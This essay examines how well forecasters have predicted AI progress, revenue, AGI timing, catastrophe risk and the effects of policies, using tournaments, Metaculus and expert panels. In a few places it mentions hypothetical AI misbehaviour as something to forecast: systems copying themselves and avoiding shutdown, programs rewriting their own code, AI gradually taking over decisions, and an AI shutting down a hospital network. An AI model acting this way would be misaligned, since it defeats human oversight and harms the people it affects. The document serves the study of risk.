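The revenue forecasts are the best evidence against the second half of the summary. AI Digest's respondents were more bullish than almost anyone, yet they expected only about half of what AI companies earned. Cotra did little better, forecasting $17 billion when the result was $30.4 billion. In a review for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes having been too bullish on benchmarks and much too bearish on revenue, the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

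Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity have erred in the other direction, by overestimating AI. In a 2025 trial, METR let experienced software developers use AI tools on some of their tasks but not on others. The developers expected the tools to make them 24% faster, and outside experts in economics and machine learning expected nearly 40%. The developers took 19% longer with AI. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but both groups' forecasts of its result were clearly wrong.

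These results are compatible because revenue measures what customers pay for AI, while productivity measures what they get from it. A company can buy AI tools for all its programmers even if the tools don't yet save any time, perhaps because it expects them to soon. If both measures are treated as "real-world impact", forecasters will seem to have both underestimated and overestimated it.

Help with biological weapons is another real-world effect that forecasters seem to have underestimated. AI Digest's crowd doubted that OpenAI would report a high CBRN rating, and Epoch AI mentions a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help. However, neither a company's rating nor a laboratory test of knowledge shows that AI has helped anyone make a weapon. AI Digest's forecasters overestimated public concern, but that may mean little, since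 many seem to have picked a small round number.

Forecasts of AI adoption could settle the argument, but nobody can score them yet. The panel's median expert expects 18% of American working hours to involve generative AI in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the public expects 10%. The median expert also expects self-driving cars to make 20% of US ride-hailing trips by then, up from 0.27%, while the public expects 12%. If the common summary is right, the public's forecasts will be closer to the actual figures.

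### Correcting for a known bias

Suppose that in January 2025 an official had concluded from Steinhardt's contest that forecasters underestimate AI progress, and had raised AI Digest's forecasts to compensate. The contest's MMLU forecast for 2022 had been about 11 points too low. Adding 11 points to the four 2025 forecasts given in percentages would have reduced their average error only from 10.1 points to 9.8. The OSWorld forecast would have been almost exactly right and the error on Cybench would have halved, but the FrontierMath forecast would have been worse, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have risen to 99%, when the result was 80.9%. Adding the MATH error of nearly 38 points instead would have put the SWE-bench Verified forecast at 126%, above the maximum possible score.

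Part of the difficulty is that scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. A forecast of 12.7% can be too low by as much as 87 points but too high by only 13, while a forecast of 88% can be too low by only 12. Forecasters will therefore tend to look too pessimistic about new, hard benchmarks and too optimistic about old ones, even if they understand AI equally well on both. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so by the time anyone has measured a bias on one benchmark, the next forecasts may be about another at a different stage.

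Forecasters also adjust for past errors. One participant in the Persuasion Tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. An official who then adds another correction is counting the same lesson twice, and can't easily tell how much the forecasters have already adjusted. The lesson also doesn't always last. Cotra's forecasts were too high on most benchmarks for 2025 and then, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), too low on software engineering for 2026.

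Revenue looks like a better candidate because it has no ceiling and the error was large. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's alone had passed $65 billion, and in late September Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but if they are right, the total had passed Cotra's median with three months to go. An official who had scaled up the forecast in proportion to Cotra's 2025 error would have planned for about $197 billion, which would be closer than $110 billion if the December figure is above roughly $154 billion. Even then, that would be one success based on one earlier error, in a market that may be close to a peak.

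A safer adjustment is to widen the range without changing the central estimate. Cotra gave revenue a 20% chance of being above $300 billion and a 20% chance of being below $60 billion, and a ministry that planned for both possibilities would have been ready for whatever those reports imply. But a plan that covers every outcome between $60 billion and $300 billion may be expensive or vague. The ministry would need a record of the same people forecasting the same kind of quantity many times to justify a more precise adjustment. The panel could supply that record for experts and superforecasters by 2028 if the institute publishes the scores.

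## Can a tournament say when AGI will arrive or how likely catastrophe is?

Nobody can build up a record of forecasting the arrival of AGI, or a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity, because each will happen once or not at all. Past attempts give little reason for confidence. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala, who analyzed 95 predictions about AI timelines and couldn't distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. Early predictions were mostly informal and vague about what would count as fulfilling them. Today's tournaments are much more careful, but nobody can yet show that this has made their forecasts more accurate.

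### How Metaculus's AGI dates have moved

The Metaculus community expected AGI in about 2070 when forecasting in 2020, and in about 2033 by early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Much of that change came within a year. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported in 2023 that the forecast for the harder of Metaculus's two questions, on the "first general AI system", had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year. By July 2023 the forecast for the easier question, on "weakly general" AI, was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the community had predicted in early 2020, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023).

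January 2026 passed without the question resolving. Saved copies of the Metaculus pages show what has happened to both dates since late 2024.

| Date of copy | "Weakly general" AI | "First general AI system" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | Anthony; Longterm Wiki |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Longterm Wiki |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
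| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus's question list |

The forecast date for the harder question has varied between 2030 and 2033. In December 2024, October 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the easier one was about two years away each time.

The community's dates also don't fit together well. In the October 2025 copy, the median answer to a related question was that superintelligence would follow weakly general AI by 33 months. Adding that to October 2027 puts superintelligence in the middle of 2030, three years before the same site expected the first general AI system. Several things may explain the gap. Medians can't strictly be added, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for the harder AGI question. A superintelligence might also lack the robotic hands to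 assemble a model car, which the harder question requires. Still, an official who quotes one of these dates should know that the others imply a rather different timeline.

### What it means when the date gets later

Every month without AGI removes the earliest dates from the forecast, which pushes the median later even if nobody has changed their mind about how fast AI is moving. In December 2024, the community gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by September 2025, 50% by December 2026 and 75% by October 2029. Interpolating between those dates gives roughly a 43% chance of arrival before late July 2026. If forecasters had learned only that it hadn't arrived by then, their median would have moved to around spring 2029. Their actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, which was 20 months later than in December 2024 but slightly earlier than the old forecast implied.

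It can be reasonable to keep predicting that AGI is two years away. Someone who thinks AGI has about a 2.8% chance of arriving in any given month, and never learns anything to change that, will always give a median of 24 months. But someone who says "two years" out of habit will give the same answer, so the forecasts alone can't distinguish the two. Sarma and colleagues mention that earlier forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, although the evidence for this habit is limited.

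A ministry can avoid some of this confusion by following the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030. That probability has no built-in tendency to rise or fall. If forecasters expect to raise it next month, they should raise it now, so a long series of changes in the same direction suggests either that they react too slowly or that the news has kept surprising them in the same way. In autumn 2026, after a METR report from inside Anthropic, many people predicted earlier dates for AGI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks a lot of them were reacting to evidence they should have acted on months before.

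Forecasters can also have good reasons to move their dates later. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues regard such changes as healthy because they show people responding to evidence. They add that the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice to decision-makers. That seems inconsistent with their warning that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time if AGI came very soon. Three more years would make a large difference, for example, to a ministry that needs four years to train staff and build a testing laboratory.

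Sometimes the date moves because different people are forecasting. Between the December 2024 and February 2025 copies, the date for the harder question moved 21 months earlier, while the number of forecasters rose from 1,437 to 1,499. Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that the newest 50 or so forecasters held about half the total weight. The 62 newcomers could therefore have moved the date that far even if no earlier forecaster had changed their mind. There was also news that winter, including OpenAI's o3, and it isn't possible to tell from the published median how much of the movement came from each. By October the date was later than it had been in December.

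*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by following named people who had each published at least two forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. Nearly all of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. Metaculus's harder question also moved earlier between October 2025 and March 2026, which makes it more likely that people in the crowd were really changing their minds. The comparison is rough because it required judging whether definitions of AGI were similar enough and guessing some of the ranges, and because people whose views haven't changed have less reason to publish a new forecast.

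### Why the expert panel's date is so much later

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

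These dates are easy to misquote because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The panel gives an 80% chance that it does and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. By the same calculation, the chance is about 30% by 2045 and reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different panelists. In October 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave a 75% chance that its harder question would be settled by 2045.

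Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Under the panel's definition, AGI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus's harder question only requires a system to pass four tests. The panel's question also depends on a majority of panelists agreeing that AGI exists, and some of them may be slow to do so.

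Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". They explain the 69-year difference partly by the time it takes to put machines to work, but also list it as an example of how much framing affects answers. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the median dates were 2060 and 2164.

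But some disagreement remains when forecasters use the same definition, and sometimes those with the stricter definition give the earlier date. Half of AI Digest's forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. This is a stricter standard than the panel's definition of AGI, since it seems to include physical work, yet their date is 20 years earlier than the panel's. The way AI Digest recruited its forecasters probably explains part of the difference.

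People on the same panel disagree widely too. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of its experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. Nobody on the panel could have been confused about what a Millennium Prize Problem was. (In September 2026, OpenAI made a claim about one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, so this disagreement may not have to wait until 2040.)

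Much of the remaining dispute is about whether larger versions of today's systems can reach AGI. Those who think so point out that performance has improved very consistently as companies have used more computing power. Doubters point to failures on unfamiliar problems, and some argue that today's systems couldn't invent the new designs needed to fix them. People also disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still disagree, so a better-worded question wouldn't resolve the dispute.

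### Forecasts of catastrophe

In its next survey, the panel forecast the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two of the scenarios described earlier, slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
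|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. AI therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the estimated risk if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave governments less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten them into acting before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

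A ministry that wanted a single figure for overall risk would have to weight the scenarios by likelihood. It can't get those weights from the panel, whose 23% for rapid progress was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. If the risk under middling progress lies between the figures in the two rows, the overall figure for 2100 is between 2% and 10%.

The panel thought smaller events were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. So superforecasters don't always give lower numbers than experts on questions about harm from AI.

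Superforecasters gave lower numbers than experts in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, which asked about human extinction. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says the experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe from any cause that kills at least 10% of people within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. Later in the interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% again for extinction from AI alone, but prefaces them with "I think". Both statements can be right only if all other causes add almost nothing to the risk, so the figures for extinction from any cause are safer to use.

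After months of trying to persuade each other, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI. In a later project, the institute tested whether this was because they hadn't taken the exercise seriously enough. It brought together 22 worried and sceptical people, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. By the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates of 25% and 0.1% had hardly moved closer together. Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. He thinks the two sides differ in their expectations about the distant future and in their beliefs about matters well beyond AI, such as how fragile the world is and whether regulation usually works.

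### Do superforecasters' records count here?

When superforecasters and experts disagree, the superforecasters' record of accuracy is an obvious reason to believe them. They earned their name on scored questions, while hardly any of the experts had been tested that way. The experts may also be biased, because people who already think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. The choice of experts affects the numbers. In 2022 the tournament's specialists gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. In 2026 the panel's experts, who include many economists and computer scientists with no special interest in catastrophe, gave 15% even when told to assume rapid AI progress.

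The case against relying on the superforecasters is that they earned their records on a different kind of question. The 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days in advance which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is a large advantage, but the end of the century is about 90 times as far away. Ordinary questions also have precedents. A forecaster asked whether a government will fall can look up how often similar governments have fallen, but there are no earlier cases of a species building machines more capable than itself.

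Superforecasters have also done poorly at predicting the speed of AI progress, the one part of the subject that anyone can check. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd isn't neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

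The panel's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress, so forecasters who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate how dangerous it will be. If the superforecasters of 2022 gave low estimates of the risk partly because they assumed slow progress, they ought to have raised them since. If they assumed instead that people would keep control of even very capable machines, faster progress is less of a reason to raise them.

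The lasting disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters shows that at least one group is wrong, but it could be the experts. So the disagreement isn't a sign that short-range skill may not carry over to distant events, as Sarma and colleagues take it to be. Tests of AI systems give slightly better evidence on whether skill carries over. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that systems that did well on ordinary questions did significantly worse in a test of conditional ones. But those systems seem to have misunderstood what a conditional question was, and superforecasters are unlikely to make that mistake.

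There is not yet any evidence on how much weight to give each group. For many decisions that may not matter, because even the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction is very high. In a world of eight billion people, that is an expected 80 million deaths, before counting anyone born later. An official could accept the superforecasters' figure and still find some precautions justified. The gap between 1% and 6% matters more for expensive measures, such as a long halt to AI development. Karger also warns that nobody knows how to get reliable answers about very unlikely events, so both figures could be far too high or too low.

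### Why long-range forecasts are hard to reward

A 50-year-old forecaster who predicts an event in 2100 will never see the score. Scoring rules also fail if one of the outcomes prevents payment. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is q but states p. Under the Brier score, the penalty is p² if humanity survives, and no one can collect a penalty if it doesn't. The expected penalty is therefore (1 − q)p², which the forecaster minimizes by saying extinction is impossible (p = 0), whatever they believe.

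AGI questions avoid that problem if people survive AGI, but the rewards are still small and distant. Metaculus's easier question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. Metaculus usually counts the time after an early settlement as zero. If it does so here and the question settles in August 2028, forecasters will get credit for less than 5% of the question's scheduled life. The question's spot score uses the forecasts standing on 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so nobody who joined later can earn one.

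Prediction markets have a similar difficulty, because traders' money stays tied up until the question resolves. Suppose a contract that pays $1 in 2050 costs 90 cents, and a trader is certain that it will pay. The profit is about 0.4% a year, so the trader would do better with a savings account unless the market pays interest. Prices can therefore stay wrong for years because correcting them isn't worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues add that few people trade on distant questions, which makes it easier for someone with money in AI companies to move a price to support the story they want told.

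### Proposed remedies

One proposed method, reciprocal scoring, scores people on how well they predict another group's forecast. Two teams work on the same question without talking to each other, and each predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can pay them within weeks. If both teams are careful and have the same evidence, each team's best guess at the other's median should be close to its own honest estimate.

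The method rewards any answer that everyone expects, even a wrong one. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other team to say 1% scores best by saying 1%, so the method penalises people who know something that others don't. It can also measure how well two sides understand each other without resolving their disagreement. The worried people and sceptics in the institute's project understood each other so well that they might have predicted each other's numbers closely while remaining 25 points apart.

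Another approach is to look for short-range questions whose answers should change people's long-range beliefs. The institute asked both sides in that project how their view of the risk from AI would change if various events happened by 2030. One question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That would worry both sides, but the sceptics thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening, and said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

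The best question the institute found would be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap, and even that assumes people will change their minds in 2030 as they now say they would. Short-range results can also fail to separate the two sides, as AI Digest's results for 2025 did. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree about how well benchmark scores indicate progress towards AGI, which Erdil expects to be decades away. To test that disagreement, a tournament would need questions on which their predictions differ, such as how many jobs AI takes over.

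Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Organisers would compare the accuracy of machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and markets, then give more weight to the long-range forecasts of whichever did best. Most long-range forecasters have no scores on AI questions now, and these tournaments would produce some. But Sarma and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to use accuracy on short-range questions to set weights for long-range forecasts. If the best forecasters of next year's benchmark scores expect AGI in 2030, they may understand AI better than others, or they may be optimists whose forecasts were accurate because AI progressed quickly that year.

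There may also be too little time to run enough rounds. If AGI arrives in October 2032, as the Metaculus crowd expected in July 2026, organisers starting now could finish only three rounds of two-year questions. Six-month questions would allow about twelve rounds, but a single strong AI model can settle most of a round's questions in the same direction, so those rounds would contain fewer independent tests than questions.

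Forecasts of milestones of this kind also test views on how capable AI will become more than views on how much harm it will do. The panel's question about an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion comes closer to testing views on harm. The panel's combined forecast is roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031, so the question could be resolved within a few years. But the panelists who expect such an event mostly have in mind cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure. Someone who correctly forecast such a disaster would have shown good judgement about power grids and software, but might still be badly wrong about whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

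## How can a forecast be tied to a policy choice?

Suppose an AI accident would cost $100 million, and a government can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve the loss. If the chance of the accident is p, the safeguard saves $50 million × p on average, so it is worth buying only if p is above 20%.

Officials who put the chance at 15% expect the safeguard to save 7.5, so they don't buy it. If a forecast raises their estimate to 30%, they expect to save 15 and buy it. But a forecast that lowers their estimate from 57% to 53% doesn't change their choice, because the expected saving only falls from 28.5 to 26.5, still far more than the cost.

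Officials can use the same calculation to decide whether a forecast is worth paying for. Suppose they start at 15% and think a tournament has a one-in-four chance of producing a forecast of 30% and a three-in-four chance of 10%. A forecast of 10% wouldn't change their decision, but at 30% they would buy the safeguard and gain 5 on average. They should therefore pay at most a quarter of 5, or 1.25, for the tournament. Officials who start at 55% and expect a forecast between 53% and 57% should pay nothing, however accurate the forecasters are, because no forecast in that range would change their decision.

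A question is worth asking if its plausible answers fall on both sides of the threshold at which the decision would change. A ministry should work out that threshold before it commissions a forecast, and will sometimes find that it doesn't need one. AI forecasts have been too imprecise for a forecast of 22% to settle a decision whose threshold is 20%.

The claim that the safeguard would halve the loss is also a forecast. If the safeguard would prevent only a quarter of the loss, the accident has to be at least 40% likely to justify the safeguard's cost, but if it would prevent 80%, a 12.5% chance is enough. Suppose officials are fairly sure that the accident has a 30% chance, but don't know whether the safeguard would prevent a tenth of the loss or most of it. They would learn more from a question about the safeguard than from another one about the accident. Yet few tournament questions on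 AI are about what a policy would change, and most are about what will happen.

### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Organisers usually ask about a law by requesting two conditional forecasts of harm, one if the law passes and one if it does not. Once the law has passed or failed, they score the forecast whose condition was met and annul the other. The difference between the two forecasts can be a badly wrong estimate of the law's effect, even if every forecaster knows all the true probabilities.

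Suppose there is a 20% chance of a warning incident, such as an AI system shutting down a hospital network. The law passes 80% of the time after an incident and 10% of the time without one. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 possible futures.

| Future | Number | Number with serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, law passes | 160 | 48 (30%) |
| Incident, no law | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| No incident, law passes | 80 | 3.2 (4%) |
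| No incident, no law | 720 | 36 (5%) |

The law passes in 240 futures, and serious harm follows in about 51 of them, or 21%. It fails in 760, and harm follows in 52, or 7%. Well-informed forecasters should therefore put the chance of harm at 21% if the law passes and 7% if it doesn't. The law lowers the risk both after an incident and without one, but these forecasts make it seem to triple the risk. This happens because an incident makes both the law and the harm more likely, which statisticians call confounding. Two-thirds of the futures with the law have had an incident, compared with about 5% of those without it.

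Officials need to compare the chance of harm if they pass the law whatever happens with the chance if they never pass it. The first is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4%, or 9.2%, and the second is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. The law therefore lowers the chance of harm by 2.8 percentage points. If the harm would cost 1,000 and the law costs 10, the law prevents an average of 28 in harm and is worth passing. An official who subtracted one conditional forecast from the other would oppose the law even if it cost nothing.

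The forecasters' answers of 21% and 7% are correct for the questions they were asked. A proper scoring rule discourages them from giving the figure officials want, which is a 9.2% chance of harm if the law passes. A forecaster who gave that answer would expect a Brier penalty about 0.015 higher than one who answered 21%.

Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is. If governments mostly pass safety laws where AI companies are already careful, a useless law will seem to reduce harm.

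### An early attempt

The AI Pathways workshop of spring 2023 was an early attempt to use conditional forecasts to compare AI policies. Metaculus ran it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development. About 20 Pro Forecasters and experts on AI and AI policy took part over two days.

The organisers began with four scenarios for 2030. In the first, society had chosen to keep AI at roughly its then-current level. In the second, an international body controlled the only superintelligent system. In the third, competing companies' systems had gradually taken over decisions until the human population began to fall. In the fourth, humanity was extinct. Experts listed developments that would make each scenario more likely, and the organisers matched the twenty or so most important developments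 with policies the US government or the leading companies might adopt. Teams then forecast how likely each policy was to be adopted after a given development, and how likely a more dangerous development was with and without the policy.

One worry at the time was that programs built around language models would rewrite their own code to become more capable. The participants gave this a 90% chance if nobody restricted models' access to their own APIs (the connections through which software calls a model) and a 67% chance if the government did. They put the chance of such a restriction by 2027 at 7%. Metaculus concluded that making the policy more likely could have a large effect. If the restriction accounted for the whole 23-point gap, a campaign that raised its chance by 10 percentage points would lower the risk by 2.3 points.

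But the workshop's other forecasts give a reason not to read the gap that way. Participants put the chance of limits on the computing power used in training at 30% by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10% if it didn't. They repeatedly said that a frightening event would make governments act. If so, API restrictions are more likely in worlds where something has already gone wrong, and they may work better than the gap suggests. Restrictions may also be more likely in worlds with unusually competent governments, in which case they may work less well than the gap suggests. These effects are harder to separate because the workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as any disaster that led a head of state, senior minister or national security adviser of one of five major powers to express concern publicly. Leaders who are worried about AI are more likely to regulate it, whether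 or not the disaster did much damage.

The case for export controls, which would have made it illegal for Americans to release powerful models openly, was weaker still. Participants gave self-improvement a 60% chance with both export controls and API restrictions, compared with 90% with one or neither. Most of that gap appeared with API restrictions alone, and export controls seem to have added only about seven points to it. Each question had five or six forecasters on average, so one person changing their mind could produce a difference of that size.

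Metaculus described the forecasts as having low to moderate resilience and hoped that later workshops would be more directly useful for policy. Convergence Analysis and Metaculus held a later workshop, Threshold 2030, in Boston in October 2024, where 30 economists, policy experts and professional forecasters considered AI's economic effects.

### Separating a policy from its causes

The most direct remedy is to ask about each situation separately. If forecasters fill in all four rows of the table above, officials can see that the law lowers the risk from 40% to 30% after an incident and from 5% to 4% without one. Weighting these risks by the 20% chance of an incident gives the overall figures officials need, which are 9.2% with the law and 12% without it. However, this covers only the causes that somebody thought to list, and every extra cause with two possible values doubles the number of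 questions. Only one row will come true, so the organisers can score only that one.

Organisers can also shorten the time in which a hidden cause could act. If a question about a Friday vote opens on Thursday, an incident has almost no time to affect both the vote and the harm. The remaining risk is that the legislators know something the forecasters don't, such as the contents of a classified report.

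Where possible, the best way to tie a forecast to a policy choice is to make the choice at random. If a regulator picked half of all AI companies at random for inspection, nothing about a company could have caused its inspection, so a difference between the forecasts for inspected and uninspected companies would reflect the inspections alone. This method is more useful for inspections, training schemes and trials than for the largest decisions, such as national laws, which parliaments don't pass at random.

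### Biological risk, with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* used the first of these remedies. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again under each of thirteen assumptions about what language models could do.

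The median expert initially put the risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The experts then kept the second assumption and added safeguards. Governments would require the most powerful models to be proprietary and protected against prompts designed to bypass their safety rules, and companies selling synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. With these safeguards, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

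The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is better evidence about a policy than anything from AI Pathways, because AI is equally dangerous in both cases. Otherwise, the experts might have been comparing a world that adopted screening because AI had become frightening with one that had no need to. The comparison still bundles several measures, so it can't show which of them accounts for the fall or whether an agency that could fund only one should choose screening. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% needs more careful interpretation, because good performance on a test can't cause an epidemic. The higher figure reflects everything else the experts would infer from that performance about AI and the world.

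Oddly, the experts also raised their estimate more if an AI system succeeded on a test than if it helped half of non-experts make a live virus. They may have thought that a system as good as top virologists could help skilled people with something worse than influenza, or they may not have compared their answers.

Later evidence casts doubt on the 1.5% conditional forecast. Most participants had expected AI not to match the virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that OpenAI's o3 already did so in April 2025. If the conditional forecast was accurate about how forecasters would react, their estimates should then have risen about fivefold. Later that year, the institute asked 77 people, again superforecasters and experts, about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1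 trillion of damage. Their median forecast was 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the samples differed, but it suggests that people are poor at predicting how a result would change their forecasts.

That later survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked for forecasts of the results of a randomised trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% did, a difference that chance could easily explain. Experts, who had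 earlier underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test, overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with 40% of the AI group expected to succeed.

Because Active Site assigned people at random, the trial measures the models' causal effect. It doesn't measure the risk of an outbreak, which also depends on how many people want to cause one and whether they could get materials. Forecasters had to judge how the results affected that risk. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of the AI group succeeded and still only 5% of the other group.

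These numbers can be used in the calculation from the start of this section. Suppose an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and the safeguards remove 68% of the risk, as in the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%. The safeguards would then save an average of about $1.4 billion a year if the annual risk is 0.2%, and about $4.8 billion if it is 0.7%. If they cost $3 billion a year, they would be justified only at the higher risk, so a repeat of the trial could change the decision and is in principle worth running. But the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, which would make a change of decision unlikely. Given how wrong they were about the original trial, an agency might reasonably want to see the result anyway.

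### Asking for a policy's effect directly

Another approach is to tell forecasters to ignore the reasons a government might have for adopting a policy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published it as a working paper, which doesn't represent the bank's views. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and the economists earned $100 an hour.

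Respondents first forecast the American economy without assuming any scenario, then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They also gave a probability for each scenario, which the misreported question on the institute's panel did not request. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability. The table shows the economists' median forecasts. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

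| AI progress | GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | Participation rate, 2030 | Participation rate, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Rapid | 3.3% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Overall forecast | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

The gap of 4.2 points in 2050 equals roughly 10 million workers. Karger and colleagues attribute it to AI but add that it isn't a clean causal effect, because a world with rapid AI progress probably differs in other ways too. For example, it might have had more investment or less war, which would also affect employment.

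Respondents estimated the effect of each of six possible policies on its own, leaving aside the political or other conditions that might lead to it. In the warning incident example, this means estimating the difference between 9.2% and 12%. The median economist thought that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax, would lower the participation rate in 2030 by two points and leave growth unchanged. The median estimate for subsidised retraining was that it would raise participation by half a point and growth by 0.1 points a year.

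Asking this way removes the confounding only if people can follow the instruction, and it makes scoring almost impossible. If Congress passes a basic income, everyone will see the participation rate that follows, but not what the rate would have been without it. Economists would have to estimate the second rate from data, and they might well disagree for years.

A forecast can also leave out outcomes that matter to the people choosing a policy. Among the six policies, a federal job guarantee had the largest expected benefit for participation, but only 13.7% of the economists supported it. More generous unemployment insurance had no expected effect on growth or participation, but 62.3% supported it, some because they thought it would make society more stable. A ministry that asked only about growth and employment would have missed social stability, which many economists based their views on.

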